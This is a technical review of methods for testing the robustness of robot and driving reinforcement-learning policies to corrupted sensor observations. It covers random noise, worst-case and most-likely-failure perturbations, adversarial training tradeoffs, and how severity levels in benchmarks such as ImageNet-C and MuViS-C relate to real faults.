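The unmodified agent lost reward fastest as failures accumulated, and its score often fell to around zero or below. An agent trained on images with Gaussian noise coped better with moderate Gaussian noise but still got noticeably worse as more inputs failed. The agent that rejected surprising inputs declined only mildly in most conditions. Stale frames lowered the scores of all the agents. In a related comparison of two ways to choose which inputs to ignore, glare destroyed the most information in a single frame but was the easiest corruption to handle, because the agent reliably identified the overexposed inputs and could switch to another input.

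The experiments in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks that records cost separately from reward, come closer to testing safety. A point-shaped robot had to reach a goal or press buttons, and a car-like robot had to reach a goal, both while avoiding obstacles and hazardous areas. Each agent had three overlapping views, one from above and two from the front. Zollicoffer and colleagues report the task score and the ratio of score to cost, on which their method was competitive. The ratio doesn't show whether an agent stayed within its cost limit. An agent with a score of 20 and a cost of 10 has the same ratio as one with a score of 60 and a cost of 30, but only the first stays within a limit of 25.

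Another set of CARLA tests gave the agent a single input and varied intensity (the paper's word for severity) and proportion on a grid. These tests produced the finding that proportion generally hurt performance more than intensity did. One plausible reason is that a world model can use prediction to cover a short gap, then correct itself at the next clean frame. If the test corrupts each frame independently with probability p, the average run of corrupted frames has length 1 / (1 − p), which is two frames at 50%, four at 75% and eight at 87.5%. Raising the intensity has no such accelerating effect, and once a frame is nearly white, more intensity can remove little else.

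Side experiments in the same paper weakly support the finding. When the proportion rose from 0.75 to 0.875, the scores of two agent variants, averaged over five corruption types, fell by 319 and 59 points. When the intensity rose from 0.625 to 0.75, the scores of two other variants fell by 52 and 43 points. But the standard deviations of the individual scores ranged from about 100 to 640 points, and no variant was tested on changes in both proportion and intensity.

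### How realistic are the driving tests?

The glare operation whitens the whole frame, so it represents glare at a tunnel exit but not most low-sun driving. Applying these corruptions to overhead maps is a bigger problem, because a real car would have to build such a map with software, from cameras, lidar, satellite positioning and a stored road map. Glare on the front camera might cause the map to omit a vehicle or show it in the wrong place, but it would not turn the map white. Pixel noise on a rendered map has no obvious physical counterpart.

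The maps also make the failures look more independent than they would be. Zollicoffer and colleagues assume that duplicate sensors would suffer the same noise, so they give the agent different kinds of data. But in a real car, several of those maps would depend on the same cameras and computer, so one fault could corrupt them together. The simulation draws each map directly from its exact record of where everything is. If the one clean input is the full map, the agent still has every vehicle's position, the signals and its route. The multi-sensor results are therefore good evidence about picking out a sound input among bad ones, but not about what happens when all the inputs fail.

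### Blind zones in a maze

*Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments* (Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues, 2024) ties the corruption to a location. A simulated robot drives through a maze ten metres square, and in each episode its sensing fails inside a square zone with sides of three, five or seven metres (9%, 25% or 49% of the floor). A robot that stops inside the zone stays blind, much as a real robot would if it stopped in a patch of glare. The corruption lasts until the robot drives out, so consecutive observations fail together.

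Some robots navigated by camera and others by lidar. Inside a zone, every camera pixel turned black. Wisniewski and colleagues call this a possible temporary failure and say it was not modelled on a particular physical attack. The lidar robots had 20 distance readings, and each reading received Gaussian noise of up to five metres. Ordinary lidar noise is a few centimetres, so this represents jamming or a serious malfunction. The lidar robots always knew the exact distance and direction to the goal, so they never lost all their information.

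The team also had to change how the simulator detected collisions. The original software inferred them from the lidar, so noise could have made it report false collisions. The new version registers physical contact. Any test that corrupts observations needs to measure safety independently of them, because otherwise the corruption directly changes the safety score as well as the agent's behaviour.

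Wisniewski and colleagues used PPO, a common learning algorithm, to train one lidar policy on clean data and another with three-metre noise zones. They plotted 100 runs of each.

| Training | Test | Reached goal | Crashed | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 79 | 21 | 0 |
| Clean | Seven-metre zone | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| With noise | Clean | 69 | 31 | 0 |
| With noise | Seven-metre zone | 49 | 51 | 0 |

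Training with noise nearly doubled the success rate in the large zone, but it also doubled the number of crashes. The policy trained on clean data mostly stood still when its readings made no sense, so its crash count hardly rose.

The reward explains why training with noise led to risky driving. The robot earned +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision and −1/50 for every other step, with a limit of 50 steps. Standing still until time ran out therefore scored −1, about the same as crashing. Suppose a robot driving blind would either reach the goal or hit a wall at step 10, and let q be its chance of reaching the goal. Ignoring discounting, its expected score is −0.18 + q − (1 − q), which is better than −1 whenever q is above 9%, so this reward favours driving on even when the chance of a crash is 90%.

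The camera tests gave a similar result. On a map without obstacles, with a three-metre blind zone around the goal, a PPO policy trained on clean images reached the goal in 5 of 100 runs. A policy trained with blind zones reached it in 75 by driving in circles until it happened to hit the goal. Wisniewski and colleagues call the riskier behaviour unacceptable for safety-critical use, even though the success rates improved.

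### Holes in a depth image

Sawant, Zanatta and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Reinforcement Learning for Navigation with Degraded Depth Measurements*, study a drone whose depth camera often returns no distance for shiny or featureless surfaces. They simulate this by adding square patches of invalid data, up to 30 pixels wide, until half the depth image is missing, and they keep the patches for the whole episode. The greyscale image stays clean, and their policy learns to use it to fill in the missing depth. The comparison policy uses only depth and was trained without corrupted images.

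| Obstacles | Depth image | Depth-only policy: success / crash | Depth-and-greyscale policy: success / crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Clean | 94.0% / 3.2% | 85.3% / 13.0% |
| 5 | Half missing | 0.1% / 34.2% | 78.3% / 20.0% |
| 20 | Clean | 74.8% / 15.7% | 66.9% / 30.2% |
| 20 | Half missing | 0.0% / 52.7% | 32.8% / 60.6% |

With five obstacles, the new policy is clearly better on corrupted images. With 20, it succeeds far more often but also crashes more often than the depth-only policy, which frequently runs out of time without hitting anything. On clean images, the new policy crashes about twice as often as the depth-only policy with 20 obstacles and four times as often with five. As in the maze, a higher success rate under corruption does not mean the robot is safer.

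The patches also imitate the real problem only loosely. They are placed at random and then stay fixed in the image, more like dirt on the lens than a shiny panel. With a shiny panel, depth data is missing wherever the panel appears in the image, so the hole moves as the drone flies and covers the obstacle the drone has to avoid.

Sawant and colleagues then flew a real drone down a 28-metre corridor with five or six panels in the way. They had switched off the camera's infrared projector, which normally casts a pattern on blank surfaces so that the camera can measure their distance. On average, 25% to 30% of the depth pixels were degraded in each flight, with peaks between 41% and 61%. The drone reached its goal in all seven reported flights. This is encouraging because the degraded pixels came from a real camera pointed at real surfaces. But seven flights are very few. Even if the true crash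 rate were 20%, as in the simulation with five obstacles and corrupted images, all seven would avoid a crash about one time in five.

### Corrupting a list of numbers

In many robot simulations, the policy receives a state vector, a list of numbers such as joint angles and speeds, instead of camera or lidar data. Testers corrupt the observations by altering that list. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) offers more than 60 base tasks, to which testers can add disturbances of different types and frequencies, although not every task supports every type. Its sample code includes Gaussian noise, uniform noise and a constant shift for observations. The code draws one random number at a time and adds it to every entry in the list. A walking robot's joint angles and speeds would then all be off by the same number despite having different units, which is hard to match to any real sensor fault. A tester simulating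 a faulty joint encoder has to alter only that joint's entry.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Reinforcement Learning Approaches using safe-control-gym* (Glossop, 2022) shows how much the timing of such errors matters. It used safe-control-gym, a package for testing the safety of robot controllers, to test four learned controllers on balancing a pole on a moving cart for up to 250 steps. The controllers observed the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and turning speed. They stayed fairly robust to white noise on these values. A constant offset that began two steps into the run, much like a sudden sensor bias, did far more harm at lower magnitudes. A jump that lasted only two steps, like an outlier, had no effect on any controller even when it was very large. All four controllers had difficulty balancing the pole when errors rose steadily, fell back and repeated. The size of an error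 therefore predicts little about its effect unless the tester also specifies how long it lasts and whether it returns.

Glossop also trained two of the controllers with noisy observations, and their reward dropped to nearly zero. In the maze, training with noise zones raised the PPO success rate in large zones, so adding corruption to training does not have a uniform effect. Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) found in the paper based on this work, *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, that the controllers were more robust to disturbed actions than to disturbed observations or physics. That ranking depends on the chosen disturbance ranges, since there is no natural way to equate a push in newtons with an angle error in radians.

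Software engineers have long tested programs with inputs that no healthy sensor could produce. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Stress Testing Autonomous Systems* describes an older tool called ASTAA, which feeds a robot's software abnormal data, such as values outside a sensor's range or inputs that make the program divide by zero, until the system behaves unsafely. It then reports the problems for engineers to fix. Even though such values are rare, they matter because one corrupted message may be enough to crash a program. The image tests find a different kind of weakness. Any array of pixel values between 0 and 255 is a valid image, so a white or frozen frame passes a range check, and a neural network that receives one still outputs an action.

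### Does the channel matter more than the strength?

The same amount of corruption can be harmless in one data channel and very harmful in another. In *PredVLA*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) replaced part of a robot arm controller's recent observations with data from an unrelated episode. Replacing half of the visual data changed the success rate by less than five percentage points in each of three groups of tasks. Replacing a quarter of the proprioceptive data, which describes the arm's own joints, lowered it by about 4 and 6 points in two groups and by 50 in the third, where the tasks differed in which object the arm had to handle. The controller succeeded in 78% of the episodes in that third group with all sensory correction switched off, so wrong joint data did more harm than no sensor data at all. The experiment used one simulated arm and an unusual controller that can work without observations,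 so the numbers may not apply to other robots.

Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison of seven models on 40 tasks under 22 kinds of disturbance. At the strongest setting, motion blur cut the success rate of the model π0.5 to 0.5%, while the complete loss of proprioception left it at 70.5%. Another model, TBD-VLA, succeeded 64.5% of the time with motion blur and 0.5% without proprioception. Which of the two models ranked higher therefore depended on which disturbance was tested.

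These rates are more useful for comparing disturbances than for measuring the damage from any one of them. π0.5 succeeded in 97% of episodes with clean data, but in only about 74% with the mildest Gaussian noise, brightness change or image compression. These changes are barely visible and very different from one another, yet success fell by about the same amount with each, which suggests that something else in the test procedure may also have lowered the scores.

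## How do random noise, worst-case perturbation and likely failure differ as tests?

Tests with the same limit on the size of a corruption can differ in how they choose it. In a random test, the corruption is drawn at random. In a worst-case test, a program searches for the corruption that harms the agent most. In a likely-failure test, the program searches for the most probable corruption that makes the agent fail. An agent can pass a random test and fail a worst-case test with the same size limit.

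### The perturbation budget

The size limit is called the perturbation budget and written ε. If o is the true observation, the corrupted observation õ must satisfy:

‖õ − o‖ ≤ ε

The bars stand for a measure of distance. Many robot studies use the largest change in any single entry, so every entry may change by up to ε. For camera images, a common limit is 8 of the 255 steps between black and white, or about 3%, a change people barely notice.

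The same ε can allow a normal error in one sensor and a large error in another. If the observation lists raw values, an ε of 0.05 allows an error of 5 centimetres in a position measured in metres and almost 3 degrees in an angle measured in radians. Many lidars are off by a few centimetres in normal use, but 3 degrees is a large error in a walking robot's tilt.

Small perturbation budgets also exclude most of the severe corruptions that testers simulate. A white frame, for example, changes dark pixels by nearly their full range, so a policy that withstands every possible change of 3% may still fail when the camera whites out.

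### Why equal size does not mean equal harm

Suppose a robot brakes when the sum of 100 sensor readings passes a threshold, and each reading may be wrong by up to ε. If all the errors point the same way, the sum shifts by 100ε. If each error is +ε or −ε at random, most of them cancel, and the typical shift is only 10ε. Suppose also that a shift of 50ε in the wrong direction stops the robot from braking. The worst case is twice that, but random errors reach 50ε in that direction only about three times in ten million.

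With d readings, the worst shift is about √d times the typical one, or 100 times for a 10,000-pixel image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves a gap of about this size for linear classifiers, which decide by a weighted sum. Neural networks show a similar gap, although they are not linear. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, the chance that a random perturbation causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of readings grows, even though a small harmful perturbation exists.

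*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) defines a case between random noise and worst-case perturbation, in which the search for a harmful perturbation may use only m randomly chosen directions out of d. For a weighted sum, the smallest harmful perturbation is then about √(d/m) times as large as in an unrestricted search. Many sensor faults are restricted in a similar way. A biased gyroscope, for example, shifts only one or a few entries of the observation.

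Robots also act on many observations in a row. Independent errors may push the steering left at one step and right at the next, whereas a worst-case search can find errors that push it the same way every time.

### The state-adversarial decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* gives worst-case tests their standard mathematical form, the state-adversarial decision process. It adds one item to an ordinary decision process, a set B(s) of the observations that an opponent may present when the true state is s. Usually B(s) contains everything within ε of s. For a fixed policy π, the worst-case score V then satisfies:

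V(s) = min over s̃ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | s̃) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

Only the policy receives the false observation s̃. If a tester starts with any guess for V and repeatedly applies the right-hand side, the result converges to the correct value, so the tester could in principle compute the worst case exactly. Real robots have far too many states for this, so testers use a search to approximate the answer. To test safety, the tester replaces reward with cost and the minimum with a maximum.

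Designing a good policy for this setting is harder than testing one. An ordinary decision process has a policy that is best in every state, but the paper proves that such a policy may not exist when an opponent chooses the observations. In its three-state example, the opponent makes the normally optimal policy choose the wrong action every time, so that policy gets no reward, while a policy that acts at random still gets some.

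"Robust" can also refer to worst-case dynamics, in which the world responds differently to the robot's actions. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) distinguishes this from robustness to worst-case observations. For example, a policy that tolerates a heavier load may still fail when its speed reading is wrong.

### Liu and colleagues' Car-Run experiment

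Liu and colleagues ran the first experiments on this problem for safe reinforcement learning in 2022. In their Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost whenever it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. The cost limit was 5 per 200-step episode, and the perturbation budget was 0.05.

| Training | Reward, no corruption | Cost, no corruption | Cost, random noise | Cost, worst-case search |
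|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 561 | 0.16 | 16.7 | 184.0 |
| Random noise | 557 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 183.8 |
| Worst-case corruption | 506 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Under the worst-case search, the cost of the car trained on clean data rose from 0.16 to 184, nearly one violation per step. Its reward also rose, from 561 to 625, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have seen an improvement. Random noise also pushed this car over its cost limit, so either test would have shown that it was unsafe. The two tests give different results for the car trained on random noise, which easily passes the random test but does as badly as the original car in the worst case.

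Training on random noise helped in some tasks. In Drone-Run, a similar task with a drone, it cut the cost from 79 to 0.04 when a search chose corruptions to maximize cost. But when the search chose corruptions to maximize reward, the cost still rose to 33. Both searches rely on learned estimates of what will happen later, so either can miss the worst corruption.

The result also depends on what the search maximises. An older method, which tries to maximise the change in the agent's actions, lowered the Car-Run reward to 501 but left the cost at 0.04. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) makes the same point about disturbances by outside actors, where the worst disturbance for the reward need not be the worst for the safety constraint. A worst-case test of safety therefore has to search for disturbances that maximise cost, or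 that maximise reward where high reward leads the agent into unsafe behaviour.

### Why a policy near its limit is fragile

Liu and colleagues proved that the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit, so any increase in that cost makes it unsafe. Their reasoning also explains the rising reward. By definition, no safe policy gets more reward than the best safe one, so a corruption that increases an optimal agent's reward always makes it unsafe.

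The car trained on clean data probably drove just below the speed limit, even though its cost of 0.16 was far below the cost limit of 5. Reward in this task mainly measures progress along the track, and it rose by only 11% as the car went from almost no violations to nearly constant ones. A car that drives just below the speed limit has almost no cost, but a small error in its speed reading can take it over the limit.

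Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the harm. Let L measure how sharply the policy reacts to its observations. If two observations differ by a distance x, the total variation distance between the resulting action probabilities (0 if they are identical, 1 if they don't overlap) is at most L·x. A small L means a smooth policy. Corrupting the observation in one state s then raises the expected future cost by at most:

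2Lε · (p_s C + γC / (1 − γ))

Here C is the highest possible cost of one step, p_s is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state on the next step, and γ is the discount factor. The bound shrinks if the policy is smoother, the budget is smaller or the robot stays further from danger.

These bounds are too loose to certify a robot. With γ = 0.995, as in the experiments, and C = 1 and L = 1 for illustration, the first bound means that a single corrupted observation at ε = 0.05 could add a cost of about 20, four times the limit. The second bound, which covers corruption throughout the episode, exceeds 160,000 with the same values and p_s = 1, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 200.

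### What 2026 work added

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* compares optimised and random perturbations on a real wheeled robot that followed an indoor track by camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs with optimised perturbations and in none of the five runs with random perturbations of the same size. The perturbations changed the compressed list of numbers that the software computes from each image, not the image itself. The experiment therefore shows that the weakness exists on real hardware, but not that glare or dirt could trigger it.

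In the same study's driving simulator, the reward stayed within 4% of its normal value while the mean cost rose from 0.01 to about 12. However, in 3 of 15 combinations of task and budget, at least one random method did as much harm as the search or more.

Most perturbation budgets apply to each step separately. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue in *TCRL* that this misses disturbances that build up over time. They limit how much the perturbation may change between steps, and let that limit grow with the size of earlier perturbations. This produces errors that resemble sensor drift more closely than errors chosen separately at each step do. But the limit never shrinks, so it restricts the opponent less and less as the episode goes on.

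### Nature does not search for weak points

A worst-case test searches for the error that will hurt a robot most, whereas fog, dirt and loose cables produce errors regardless of the harm they do. A failure that only a search can find may never happen in operation and, judging by the √d argument, chance alone will rarely produce it when a policy has many inputs. A worst-case result also comes without a probability, so nobody can convert a cost of 184 into violations per year.

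This objection is weaker for errors that persist. If a robot's software stores a wheel diameter that is slightly too small, the speed reading is too low at every step. An ordinary calibration mistake could then do much the same harm as an opponent, if a low speed reading is what makes the Car-Run car break its limit. Testers can check for this by comparing the perturbation a search finds with known sensor faults.

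Random trials can also miss serious weaknesses. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, tested a simulated four-legged robot with random pushes of up to 100 newtons along each axis, and it never fell in 1,000 trials. An opponent trained by reinforcement learning, with the same force limit, made it fall every time. A hundred volunteers with a background in robotics then had five minutes each to topple the robot by joystick, with some control over its movement commands as well, and only three succeeded.

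If a robot takes a thousand random pushes without falling, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.3% per push. A robot pushed ten times a day could still fall about 11 times a year. The figure holds only for pushes drawn the same way as those in the test.

### Limiting the search to field conditions

One compromise is to let an opponent search only among disturbances that robots meet in the field. Shi and colleagues tested a walking controller this way, one that a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robotics competition. The opponent could add errors of up to 3 degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation. Motion-capture measurements had shown peak errors of almost 3 degrees on a flat indoor floor, and errors outdoors tend to be larger. The researchers did not add errors to the joint sensor readings because modern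 joint sensors have negligible errors.

They also limited how fast the errors could change. An error took at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to its maximum, and a penalty during training discouraged abrupt changes. Without the penalty, the opponent switched the errors rapidly between the extremes, which real estimation errors don't do.

The opponent could also alter the speed and turning commands. Both in simulation and on hardware, the robot kept its balance when orientation errors stayed within 2 degrees and lost it at 3 degrees. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness wasn't an artefact of the simulator.

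Further simulations added small forces on the feet. No single kind of disturbance made the robot fall, but every combination of two kinds did. This controller would have passed a test that corrupts only the sensors. The limits make each disturbance realistic on its own, but the opponent still chooses how they coincide. The test shows that such a fall is physically plausible, but not how often it would happen.

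### Searching for the most probable failure

Another compromise is to build probability into the search. Delecki, Itkina and colleagues (2022), in *How Do We Fail?*, looked for the most likely sequence of disturbances that makes a driverless car's perception software fail. If aₜ is the disturbance at step t, the task is:

maximise Σₜ log p(aₜ) subject to the system failing

Adding log probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the search treats disturbances at different steps as independent. This is reasonable for raindrops but not for mud, which stays on the sensor from one step to the next.

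In a simple example, each lidar point on one nearby car has a 0.1 probability of vanishing. Each additional missing point makes a pattern nine times less likely, so the most probable failure is the one with the fewest missing points. The search found a failure with 15 points missing at a single time step, after which the software estimated that the car was facing almost exactly the wrong way. A worst-case method removed 112 points, some at every step, until the software no longer detected the car. Under this model, that pattern is about 10⁹³ times less likely than the 15-point failure.

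Delecki and colleagues then applied a physical model of rain to 123 scenes that a real car had recorded in clear weather. They counted a failure when the software lost track of another vehicle, misplaced it by more than two metres or badly mispredicted its path. In heavy rain of 20 to 40 millimetres per hour, their search found failures in 51% of scenes and random search in 25%. In lighter rain, the figures were 32% and 22%. The worst-case method found failures in 69% of scenes, but they judged its disturbances unlikely in the real world.

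In one scene, simulated rain made a car that was driving straight appear to turn into the test car's lane, an error that could cause needless hard braking. But the scenes were recordings, so the test car could not react, and the study counted perception errors instead of collisions.

The most likely failure may still be very rare. Its probability is that of one exact pattern of disturbances, not the failure rate, which includes every pattern that causes a failure. The ranking of failures by likelihood also depends on how accurate the rain model is. But a probable failure is more useful than an extreme one to an engineer deciding what to fix first.

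### The price of adversarial training

The usual remedy for worst-case weaknesses is adversarial training, in which the agent learns from observations that an opponent has corrupted. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, it removed nearly all violations in Car-Run but reduced the normal reward by 10%. The reduction was 40% in Car-Circle, where the car drives in a circle within a safe zone, and 56% in the drone version of that task. The protection was also incomplete, as one trained policy in Drone-Run still had a safety cost of 13, above the limit of 5.

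In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) trained 456 models for three robot tasks. They concluded that the loss in ordinary performance from adversarial training outweighed the improvement in robustness by an order of magnitude. In one task, steering a simulated car from camera images, most models with standard training completed all 200 runs in summer and winter conditions without leaving the road, while no model trained with a large perturbation budget could drive safely. Adversarial training also made the cars worse at handling natural changes in their surroundings, causing more crashes in autumn and night scenes, which none of the models had seen in training.

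In a second task, a network recognised hand gestures that switch a robot's modes. With standard training, the ResNet50 network had an accuracy of 93.5% on new images, but only 2.3% under attack. Adversarial training with a medium budget raised its accuracy under attack to 77% and lowered its ordinary accuracy to 69%. The largest network, trained with an improved method, reached about 89% on both measures, though the best network with standard training still scored 94% on ordinary images.

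In the third task, a robot navigated by lidar, and the training guaranteed that it would never drive forward when the readings showed an obstacle ahead. The accuracy of its commands fell from about 84% to 78% with the mildest guarantee and to about 53% with the strictest. Earlier trials on the physical robot had suggested that it needed 80% accuracy.

Newer results show that the performance lost by training against an opponent depends on the method. Shi and colleagues retrained their walking controller with the opponent in only 5% of cases and kept the disturbances within field limits. The robot then withstood orientation errors of up to 5 degrees, and its average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 metres per second. Xu and colleagues report that their 2026 training method lowered safety penalties by a factor of up to 190 and earned up to 1.34 times the reward compared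 with existing methods, although they measured this under the kind of attack it was designed to resist.

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* found that adversarial training gave inconsistent protection against a new attack. Training the policy to respond smoothly worked better. In Car-Circle, the best version cut the safety cost from 97 to 0.8, but in Drone-Run smoothing halved the normal reward. Some Car-Run policies trained with a different learning algorithm drove more slowly and earned 7% to 15% less reward. They had no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their safety cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the faster car.

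## What does a severity level measure?

A perturbation budget ε limits how much an observation may change. Tests with fog, blur or dirt usually use a severity level instead, often a whole number from 1 to 5. Each level corresponds to a setting in a particular program, so "level 5" can barely alter an image in one program and make it unrecognisable in another.

### The five levels of ImageNet-C

The five severity levels come from image classification. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) corrupted test photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, in 15 ways, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, snow and JPEG compression. They applied each corruption at five levels, producing 75 corrupted versions of the test set, which they named ImageNet-C. Later benchmarks for object detection copied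 the five levels.

A severity level is a position in a list of constants. These lists appear in YAMLE, a machine-learning software package that contains an adapted copy of the code. For Gaussian noise on photographs of ordinary size, the five values of σ are 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 and 0.38. For images up to 32 pixels wide, they range from 0.04 to 0.10, so level 5 on one of these images is weaker than level 2 on an ordinary-sized photograph. The strongest noise in Chen and colleagues' robot-arm tests, 0.05, would fall below level 1 for ordinary-sized photographs.

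For fog, the program draws a random cloud pattern p with values between 0 and 1, adds it to the image and rescales the result. If the brightest pixel in the image is white, this gives:

x̃ = (x + cp) / (1 + c)

The constant c rises from 1.5 at level 1 to 3 at level 5. Because the formula contains no distance, level 5 leaves a quarter of the original contrast in both a pedestrian two metres away and a building 200 metres away. Real fog would barely reduce the pedestrian's contrast if the building were still visible, so no visibility in metres corresponds to level 5.

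Hendrycks and Dietterich knew that some corruptions are harder than others. They therefore divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012:

CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

Here E(s, c) is the share of images the network gets wrong at level s of corruption c. ResNet-50, a later network, scored 57% for brightness and 89% for frosted-glass blur, so it improved on AlexNet far more for brightness than for blur. The score is a reasonable way to rank classifiers, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether a robot can work in fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define robustness as an average weighted by how often each corruption occurs in the world, but their overall score gives all 15 corruptions the same weight.

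### Same level, different strength

Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how the levels change images. One of their measures, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, can be converted into the typical change in a pixel, which the table gives as an approximate percentage of the range from black to white.

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
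|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise | 8 | 11 | 16 | 22 | 29 |
| Spatter on the lens | 1 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Colour saturation | 7 | 9 | 7 | 17 | 23 |
| Frost | 24 | 30 | 33 | 30 | 32 |
| Elastic stretching | 19 | 23 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

Frost at level 1 changes pixels about four times as much as JPEG compression at level 5. The steps between levels are also uneven, and in three of the rows the values fall as well as rise. The constants in YAMLE explain one of these reversals, because levels 1 and 2 of the saturation corruption fade the colours while levels 3 to 5 intensify them. Spatter changes from water to mud at level 4, so a model that handles level 3 and fails at level 4 may have trouble with any amount of mud.

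Becker and colleagues also found that two programs with a "Gaussian blur" function apply very different amounts of blur at the same severity level. They warn that the size of a change does not predict how hard the task becomes. Brightening an image alters nearly every pixel but may leave every object easy to recognise, while a small patch of mud can hide a child.

### Scaling faults to the signal

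*Reliable Virtual Sensing* takes its unit of severity from the data. Its benchmark, MuViS-C, gives each model a short window of sensor readings and rescales each sensor's readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It then applies one of ten faults to one sensor, with a severity s between 0 and 1 and a maximum k of 3. If xₜ is the rescaled reading at step t in a window of T steps, counted from zero, four of the faults are:

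- Bias: x̃ₜ = xₜ + sk
- Linear drift: x̃ₜ = xₜ + sk · t / (T − 1)
- Noise: x̃ₜ = xₜ + εₜ, where εₜ comes from a bell curve with standard deviation sk
- Stuck value: x̃ₜ = sk

The value 3 comes from a rule of thumb that treats any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean as an anomaly.

Suppose a robot's speed readings have a mean of 1 metre per second and a standard deviation of 0.4. At s = 0.5, sk is 1.5 standard deviations, or 0.6 metres per second. A bias makes a true speed of 0.8 read as 1.4. Drift produces an error that grows from zero at the start of the window to 0.6 at the end. Noise adds errors with a standard deviation of 0.6, so at a true speed of 0.8 about one reading in eleven would be negative. A stuck sensor reports 1.6 regardless of the robot's true speed.

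For a stuck value, severity therefore sets the value at which the sensor sticks. At severity 0 the sensor has still failed and reports only its long-run average. One of the benchmark's neural networks, a transformer called TST, made errors 72% larger when a sensor stuck at its average. The average increase over the severities above zero was 153%, so nearly half of that increase was already present at severity 0.

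MuViS-C summarises the results in three measures, all based on the root-mean-square error, a typical size for the model's mistakes:

- mPC, the mean error over every fault, every sensor and 20 severities from 0.05 to 1
- rPC, which is mPC divided by the error on clean data
- s_cross, the lowest severity at which any fault on any sensor makes the model no better than always guessing the mean of its training data

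The results for estimating a tyre's temperature show why one number isn't enough. A neural network called ModernTCN had the lowest error on clean data, 2.4, but its mPC was 11.4, the highest of the nine models, and its rPC was 4.8. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, had a clean error of 3.7 and an mPC of 4.4, so its rPC was only 1.2. But both models had an s_cross of 0.05, the lowest severity tested, which means that at least one apparently tiny fault made each of them useless for this task.

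That fault may not have been tiny, because a sensor that sticks at severity 0.05 is as useless as one that sticks at severity 1. To interpret s_cross, a tester has to know which fault caused the crossing. Faults of equal severity also differ widely in the harm they do. Averaged across models and datasets, the mildest fault, a soft form of saturation, raised the error by 7%, while a stuck value raised it by 92%.

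### Three standard deviations of what?

The standard deviation in MuViS-C describes how much the measured quantity varies in normal use, and contains almost no information about how wrong the sensor tends to be. If a robot's turning speed has a standard deviation of 20 degrees per second, the lowest severity, 0.05, gives its gyroscope a bias of 3 degrees per second. That is 300 times the 0.01 degrees per second that a cheap chip might have after calibration. For a thermometer in a hall where the temperature varies by only 0.2 degrees, the highest severity is an error of 0.6 degrees, which many working thermometers have.

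The unit also changes with the robot. If a warehouse robot's speed has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres per second and a car's has one of 10, a full-severity bias is 0.6 metres per second on the warehouse robot and 30 on the car, although both may use the same type of wheel encoder. MuViS-C was built to compare models across nine unrelated datasets, and a common scale is useful for that. To test one robot, it is better to start from the datasheet or the repair log and work out s afterwards.

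In these formulas, bias and drift only raise a reading. For a speed sensor this is the safer direction, since a robot that overestimates its speed will tend to slow down. Drift also restarts in each window, and some windows have only 20 readings. At ten readings a second, the error in such a window would grow from zero to its maximum in about two seconds. A gyroscope that warms up over several minutes would instead show an almost constant bias within any one window.

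The three-standard-deviation rule also doesn't guarantee that a full-severity fault looks abnormal. If the true reading is one standard deviation below the mean, a bias of three standard deviations moves it to two above the mean, and a detector using the same rule would accept it. *Reliable Virtual Sensing* did not test whether the ranking of models would change with a different k.

### Visibility in metres

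*SLAM Adversarial Lab* (Hefny, Dantu and Ko, 2026) defines severity in physical units. The paper's software, SAL, tests visual SLAM programs, which work out a robot's path from camera images while building a map of its surroundings. SAL adds disturbances to recordings made in good conditions. It sets rain in millimetres per hour, fog by visibility in metres, and motion blur by the car's speed and the camera's exposure time.

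In SAL's fog model, a surface with brightness J at distance d appears with brightness:

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = e^(−βd)

The first term is the light from the surface that gets through the fog. The second is daylight that the fog scatters into the camera, and A is the brightness of the fog at a great distance, which is also that of the sky at the horizon. The constant β sets how quickly the fog absorbs and scatters light, and SAL calculates it from the visibility V:

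β = 3.912 / V

The contrast of an object against the horizon is the difference in brightness divided by the brightness of the sky, (A − I)/A. Substituting the first formula gives:

C(d) = (A − J)/A · e^(−βd) = C₀ · e^(−3.912 d/V)

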